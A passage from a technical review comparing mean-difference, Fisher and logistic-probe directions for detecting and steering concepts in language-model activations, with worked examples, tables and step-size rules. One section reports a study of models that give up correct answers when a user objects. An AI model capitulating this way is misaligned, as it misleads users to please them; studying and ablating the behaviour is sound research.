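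The same λ can have a strong effect in one model and a negligible effect in another because activations differ greatly in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Since B is at most 1/4, λ = 0.01 adds at least 0.04 to every variance, which is four times the average in the Llama model but negligible in the Gemma model. The gap between 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty could therefore partly reflect different activation scales in Llama and Qwen.

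Within Qwen, the cosine is 0.98 for compassion and 0.80 for honesty. Scale is a weaker explanation for this gap, because the model and penalty setting were the same. Greater overlap is a plausible cause, but δ for honesty may also lie at a different angle to the main directions of within-class variation. Refitting the probes with several penalties would help to separate these explanations. If the cosine for compassion fell sharply as the penalty weakened, its high value would be partly due to the penalty.

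An informal online comparison from 2023 tested several methods on activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, using pairs of everyday situations in which one was more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression was the most accurate, at about 83%, but at a middle layer its direction had low cosine similarity to all the others, including the mean difference.

The choice of layer can matter more than the method. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed the mean difference at successive layers for 17 concepts in 29 models. Across the layers around a peak in a concept's separation, the average cosine between the first and last directions was only 0.285.

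### Changes of dataset

A covariance correction can help or harm detection on new data. In the truth and length example, the Fisher direction did worse than the mean difference when the two entries were no longer correlated. But the correction can also protect against a confound.

Suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 or -1 depending on the label, and the second is 2 or -2 depending on an irrelevant attribute, both with added noise of variance 1. In the training data, the attribute matches the label 95% of the time. The mean difference is (2, 3.6), so it relies mainly on the irrelevant attribute. The Fisher direction is about (2, 2.05), because the 5% of mismatches increase the second entry's within-class variance, which reduces its weight. Both directions are about 94 to 95% accurate on the training distribution. If the attribute matches the label only half the time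 in new data, accuracy falls to 55% for the mean difference and 61% for the Fisher direction.

Results on data from new sources are also mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on questions in other styles. The two directions had similar AUROCs in most styles. On clinical notes, which use telegraphic shorthand, the mean difference had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

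The paper suggests that the penalty made the logistic probe rely too much on the textbook style. But a stronger penalty generally moves the logistic direction towards the mean difference, so a penalty that was too weak would be a better explanation.

Testing a probe on data from the same source as its training data may not reveal that it relies on a confound. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) trained logistic probes on data in which it varied how strongly an irrelevant attribute was associated with the concept. On the CEBaB dataset, raising the strength setting from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probes' sensitivity to the attribute from about 0 to 0.63 in one model and from 0.13 to 0.83 in another. Erasing the attribute reduced the sensitivity to 0.14 and 0.34, respectively, and changed the measure of detection by less than 0.01. The experiments did not include the mean difference, which would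 also pick up such an attribute.

Much of the evidence that covariance correction helps detection comes from test data that resemble the training data. This is true of the RAPTOR comparison and of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, in which they fitted and tested the truthfulness directions on the same benchmark. On new sources, the logistic direction's clearest lead is 0.04, on real high-stakes conversations. The mean difference leads by more than that on the medical notes and in the last-token results for Roleplaying.

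### Ranking and calibration

None of the AUROC results test the density-ratio estimate itself, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The AxBench scores could not be used for such a test either, because Wu and colleagues scaled each probe's weight vector to length 1 and then mapped its scores on the test data to a range from 0 to 1.

A fall in AUROC on a new source suggests that a score's calibration has changed. Suppose the averaged logistic score for high stakes were perfectly calibrated on the training source, with normally distributed scores of equal variance in both classes. The class means would then be 3.5 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.993, but only 1.1 apart at the AUROC of 0.774 on the real conversations. If the spread within each class and the midpoint between the classes stayed the same, the score would be about three times the true log density ratio.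 At equal base rates, a score of 5 would imply odds of 148 to 1, when the correct odds were less than 5 to 1.

Results that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy and F1, reflect both how well a direction ranks examples and how well it is calibrated. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect hallucinated answers to questions. At the best single layer, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate and linear regression, which is closely related to the Fisher direction, was 92.0% accurate. When they transferred the directions to a more general hallucination test, logistic regression had an accuracy of 71.0% and an F1 of 0.24, while linear regression had an accuracy of 78.6% and an F1 of 0.62.

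Together, those figures imply that the logistic detector correctly flagged about 5% of all the texts and the linear-regression detector about 17%. The logistic direction may have ranked the new texts badly, or its threshold may have been too high. Measuring AUROC would distinguish these two explanations. If the threshold was too high, lowering it would solve the problem.

The score's zero point matters when a steering method uses it to decide whether to act. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* leaves tokens above the logistic boundary unchanged and moves those below it towards honesty. The paper calls this boundary calibrated, but on Llama the activations of neutral text from general benchmarks fell near or below it. One of the two methods therefore steered text unrelated to honesty, and the model's general abilities declined. The classifier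 learned the boundary from averages over whole replies, but steering applies it to single tokens, whose scores have a different distribution. Correcting for that difference would require calibration on single tokens from the kinds of text to be steered, rather than on held-out replies.

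## Which direction changes the model's behaviour

In most direct comparisons, the mean difference or a direction close to it changes a model's output more than the logistic or Fisher direction does, even where the mean difference is the worse detector. The logistic fit still helps with steering because it provides a threshold for when to act and a scale for how far to move an activation.

### Why a good detector may steer badly

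The log density ratio depends only on the two populations of activations at one layer, and logistic regression estimates it from those activations and their labels, without using what the later layers compute. Two models could have the same activations at layer 15 but different weights from layer 16 onwards. They would have the same density ratio and logistic direction, but a step along that direction might change one model's output and not the other's.

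Adding a small step v to the activation changes an output quantity, such as the log odds of "TRUE" against "FALSE", by about g·v, where g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the activation. The later layers determine g. In the earlier example with a truth entry and a length entry, suppose these layers use only the truth entry, so that g = (1, 0). A step of length 1 along δ changes the output by 1, and a step of the same length along the Fisher direction changes it by 0.78. If the later layers instead subtract the contribution of length, g = (1, -0.8), and the Fisher step changes the output by 1.28, while the δ step still changes it by 1. The samples are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which direction steers better.

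The difference can be very large when an entry is informative but varies very little. Suppose one entry has class means of 1 and -1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has means of 0.1 and -0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated within each class. The mean difference δ is (2, 0.2) and the Fisher direction is (2, 500). The Fisher score makes almost no errors, while the mean-difference score is 84% accurate. But if the later layers use only the first entry, a step of length 1 changes the output by 0.995 along δ and by 0.004 along the Fisher direction.

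δ is the pattern that corresponds to the Fisher filter, so adding it reproduces every average change that accompanies the concept, including any that the later layers use. This is a reason to expect δ to work well in general, but the later layers may not respond to an average change as they do to a real positive example.

### The first comparisons

In 2023, Li and colleagues tried ITI with the logistic probe's weights and with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker cite that work as early evidence that the mean difference can steer better than the probe's weights. Later comparisons, including the one in ODESteer, still used the logistic version as their ITI baseline.

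Marks and Tegmark regard the tilt of the logistic direction away from the truth direction as a weakness. They tested both directions on LLaMA-2 models. Each prompt contained two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, already marked true or false, and a third for the model to judge. They shifted the activations at the end of the third statement, where their earlier swaps had changed the verdict. They had found the directions using statements on other topics, such as cities and comparisons of numbers. The table shows how far adding each direction moved the verdict on false statements towards "TRUE". A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

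| Training data | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in every row. When the directions were instead subtracted to make true statements look false, the logistic direction did slightly better in the 70B model for both city datasets (0.99 against 0.89, and 1.00 against 0.95). Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy would not have predicted the large differences in the 13B model.

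Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the effect of the mean difference in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. The result in the last row is odd because the likely and unlikely texts are neither true nor false. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so this direction may have changed the verdict by making a statement seem probable.

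However, part of the gap probably comes from step length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. This makes the logistic steps shorter than δ. A logistic step at 60 degrees to δ would cover only a quarter of the distance between the class means along δ.

### Comparing directions at equal side effects

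Sadeghi and Becker controlled for step length by comparing directions at strengths that disturb the model equally on unrelated text. They steered with their family of directions, (Σ + λI)^-1 δ, which approaches the direction of the mean difference δ as λ grows. They did not test trained logistic probes.

They steered along each direction by adding to the activation a step proportional to its length. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering. They tried six strengths and interpolated to find the steering effect at a fixed divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 nats, depending on the model and concept. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the increase in the log probability of a question's true answer relative to its most probable false answer. For sentiment, it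 was the increase in the log odds of positive against negative words after a review.

The next table gives the ranges of λ that performed within one standard error of the best for detection and for steering. Values of λ are in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. The last two columns show how strongly the direction at λ = τ steers compared with δ. The original runs fitted the directions on texts that differed from the steering prompts, while the matched runs used the same format for both.

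| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ, original texts | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5 9B | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5 9B | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
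| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was in all six cases. The best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. This was also true with matched texts and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Rotating activations instead of adding to them gave the same order in the four cases where rotation produced a large enough side effect to compare.

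It is less clear whether the mean difference, δ, is the best choice. For sentiment, an intermediate direction was 27 to 56% more effective than δ on held-out reviews, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 130% figure for Gemma can be explained by a weaker δ rather than a better alternative, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of δ from 0.56 to 0.19.

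A simple model, in which the output responds only to the part of a step that lies along δ, explains most of the pattern. It predicts that a direction's effect relative to δ is its cosine with δ times the ratio of the step lengths that the side-effect limit allows. At λ = τ, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and the limit allowed steps only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as for δ, which was not enough to make up for the angle. Across the 14 directions in each case, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The simple model underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where part of the step perpendicular to δ must also have contributed.

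The steering effects were small. In Llama, δ raised the truthfulness measure by 0.33 nats, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against the most likely alternative by 1.4 and may not change which answer the model gives. Reading the curves at side effects from a quarter to four times the chosen level still put the best steering direction at 3τ or more in every case, but these readings have no confidence intervals.

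The mean difference was also harder to transfer between models than the probe. When each was transferred under its own rule, the probe kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, while the mean difference kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect. These percentages measure different things. The linear maps between models also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps.

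### Least-squares probes and low-variance directions

Real activations have a close counterpart to the entry with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the earlier example. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted least-squares probes that read a quantity accurately from a network's activations but had almost no effect on its output. The probes were linear regressions rather than classifiers because their targets were continuous.

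Emneby and colleagues tested directions in two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction of the next symbol depends only on the probabilities of these states given the sequence so far, so the researchers knew exactly how the output should change with those probabilities. The second was Llama-2-7B, from which they read the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model used that direction for birth year, its prediction should move to the second person's decade.

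The table compares ordinary least squares, ridge regression and distributed alignment search (DAS). Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss. DAS uses gradient descent to search for the direction whose replacement has the intended effect on the output, regardless of how well that direction can be read. The errors are mean squared errors, in different units for the two networks.

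| Network and method | Reading error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
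| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Without intervention, Llama also had an error of 13.7, or a typical miss of 3.7 decades. The ridge direction reduced the miss to 2.7 decades and DAS reduced it to 2.5, so even the best single direction only partly controlled the output.

The formula for the weights shows where least squares goes wrong. Along a principal component of the activations with variance σ², the weight is

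covariance with the target / (σ² + λ/n),

where n is the number of samples. A component unrelated to a target of variance 1 still has a chance covariance of about σ/√n. With 8,000 samples and σ = 0.01, this covariance is about 0.0001, but without a penalty the formula divides it by 0.0001 and gives a weight of about 1.1. A useful component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets only 0.25. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best for Llama, the unrelated component's weight falls to 0.00009 and the useful one's only to 0.19.

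Testing on held-out data may not reveal the problem. For Llama it did, as the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new people. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe still read held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Sampling noise cannot be the cause, because the main results for this network used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some directions really did covary with the target, but the network did not use them. A single component with a variance of about 10^-18 held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight.

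Emneby and colleagues also checked whether components that have no effect separately might have one together. They ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama and found no direction that changed the output.

The effect on Llama's output was greatest at an intermediate penalty λ and declined beyond it. One possible reason is that a very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to the components' covariances with birth year, and chance covariances are largest for components with high variance. The largest component in Llama had a variance of 25,570, so its covariance with birth year could easily reach 1.8 by chance. The best ridge direction had a variance of only 3.8, so its covariance with birth year could not exceed 2.0. An intermediate penalty reduces the weights of components with very low or very high variance.

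This bears on concept directions because the same formula applies when the target is a label of 1 or 0. As the penalty λ grows, the ridge direction then moves from the Fisher direction to the mean difference, through the same family that Sadeghi and Becker tested. Logistic regression has no such formula, and Emneby and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover it. They chose λ by its effect on the output without splitting the data. This slightly favours ridge, but far too little to explain a hundredfold difference in the small transformer. RAPTOR tunes its penalty by validation accuracy, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that higher accuracy does not necessarily give a reliable direction for intervention. Choosing a logistic probe's penalty by its effect on the output would be a natural next experiment.

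### When the mean difference steers unreliably

Even the mean difference works well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applying contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. A vector's effect can vary from one prompt to another, and on some prompts it is the opposite of what was intended.

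Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One was how similar in direction the differences between paired positive and negative activations were. If these differences all have the same length and an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, their cosine with the mean difference averages about 0.32. This corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so the mean difference poorly represents any particular pair. If the average cosine between differences is 0.5, the angle is 45 degrees.

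The other predictor was how well the positive and negative activations separated along the mean difference, δ. Concepts that are easier to detect along δ therefore tend to be easier to steer along δ. This is compatible with the previous results, which compared several directions for the same concept. Replacing δ with a direction that separates the same samples better would not necessarily improve the steering.

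Braun also computed a mean-difference vector for each of seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors does not by itself mean that they have different effects. He attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single linear direction approximates poorly.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, removed mean-difference directions instead of adding them. They studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models factual questions and replied to the answers with objections such as "Are you certain about that?" For each question, they computed the difference between the mean activations when the model switched to a wrong answer and when it kept the right one. They then averaged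 these differences over questions.

They tested three of these directions by replacing every activation x with x - (x·v)v, which removes its component along the unit vector v. They did this at every layer, on questions they had not used to fit the direction. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
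|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | -2.1 (-5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | -4.8 (-8.3 to -1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | 1.4 (-2.0 to 4.8) |

The direction in the 1.5B model detected capitulation better than chance, with an AUROC above the 0.580 threshold that Aamir and Bin Adil obtained by shuffling the labels within questions. But removing the direction had no significant effect. They conclude that a direction's AUROC predicts its causal relevance better than the AUROC's statistical significance does.

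Three models are little evidence for that conclusion. The interval for the 1.5B model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the data don't rule out an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. The result for Llama 8B is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction of that size, though 13% of Llama 8B's generations fell into repetitive loops, equally often with and without the removal. Even in the 7B model, about three-quarters of the capitulation remained. The study didn't test logistic or Fisher directions, so it cannot show whether removing another direction would have reduced capitulation more.

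### A threshold and a step size from the logistic fit

The mean difference gives a direction but no rule for when to steer or how strongly. A logistic probe provides both, because its logit shows how far an activation is from a chosen probability. Gao and colleagues use a rule from an earlier method called GCAV. A step of length α along the unit vector w/|w| raises the logit by α|w|, so the length needed to reach a target is

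α = (target logit - current logit) / |w|.

Suppose an activation has a logit of -2, the target probability is 0.9 and |w| is 0.5. The target logit is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, so α = (2.2 + 2)/0.5 = 8.4. If the logit is already above 2.2, α is zero. To remove a concept, one uses a low target probability and steers only activations whose probability is above it. The weights must be in the original coordinates of the activations, not the standardised ones.

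The target probability is defined for the class proportions in the training data. With 100 positive and 900 negative samples, a logit of 2.2 corresponds to a log density ratio of 4.4. To reach a log density ratio of 2.2 instead, the target logit would be 0, and the same activation would need a step of only 4.

Errors in the probe's scale also change the step. If a strong penalty halves w and b, the logit in the example becomes -1, |w| becomes 0.25 and α rises to 12.8. If the training samples are separable and a weak penalty makes w and b ten times as large, α falls to 4.4. As w and b grow further, α approaches 4, the distance to the hyperplane. Calibration on held-out texts therefore matters for steering as well as for scoring.

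The scale and threshold can also be used with a direction other than w. Dividing by w·v instead of |w| gives the step size along any unit vector v that has a positive dot product with w. If the cosine between v and w is 0.5, the step in the first example doubles to 16.8.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simpler combination, in which a probe decides whether to steer and the mean difference supplies the direction. The probe was a covariance-corrected one from their family, not a logistic regression. They steered models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Ideally, a model would decline to answer the questions it would otherwise get wrong and keep its correct answers. They compared the probe with a gate that uses only the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of how uncertain the model's output is.

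Each cell below shows two increases in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points. The first is among uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts. The second is among questions the model had answered correctly.

| Model | Always steer | Steer if the probe flags the question | Steer if entropy is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 |
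| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 |

The probe protected some correct answers in Llama and Qwen. It also did better than steering every question more weakly. At the strength where Qwen lost the same number of correct answers, steering every question gained only 12.2 points on uncertain errors. But the entropy gate, which needs no activations, was about as useful overall. In Gemma, the gates protected only one correct answer out of 644.

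The probe's direction also steered this concept nearly as well as the mean difference did. It produced 73 to 100% of the mean difference's increase on uncertain errors, depending on the model, so the difference between the directions that detect a concept and those that steer it varies by concept.

### Reaching the target score without changing the behaviour

The step-size rule guarantees that the activation reaches a given score, but the score doesn't depend on how later layers use the activation. In the example with the quiet entry, the average negative activation is (-1, -0.1) and has a log density ratio of -52. A step of 0.21 along the Fisher direction raises this to 52, the score of the average positive activation. The step changes the second entry from -0.1 to 0.11 but moves the first by less than 0.001, and the later layers use only the first. Large weights on a quiet direction make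 |w| large, so the rule gives a tiny step.

Emneby and colleagues observed the same failure in the small transformer. For each target, they computed the smallest change to the activation that would make the probe output exactly the intended probabilities of the hidden states. With the least-squares probe, the output reached its target, but the network's predictions barely changed.

Steering along a direction that affects the output can still fail at high strengths. The logit rises in proportion to the steering strength α without limit, but the probability of a particular word may rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for mean-difference steering in a simplified model, where a linear map turns the steered vector directly into the logits of the next token. Steering multiplies the odds between two tokens by e^(α(M1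 - M2)), where M1 and M2 measure, on a log scale, how much more probable each token is after positive contexts than after negative ones. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at the current strength, and that average rises with α.

Suppose the model is choosing among three words. Two fit the concept and have M values of 2 and 1, and the third is unrelated and has an M of -1. Their initial probabilities are 5%, 15% and 80%. At α = 1, they are 34%, 38% and 27%, so both relevant words have gained. At α = 3, the first word has risen to 87% and the second has fallen to 13%, below its starting value. The combined probability of the two relevant words has increased again, but the model now uses the second much less often. With a realistic vocabulary, the same process would make the text repetitive.

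Taimeskhanov and colleagues report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions. The strength at which a word's probability peaks differs between contexts, which is a reason to choose α separately for each prompt, as the logistic rule does. But the probe's logit doesn't show where that peak is, so someone choosing a target probability still has to try several values and read the model's output.
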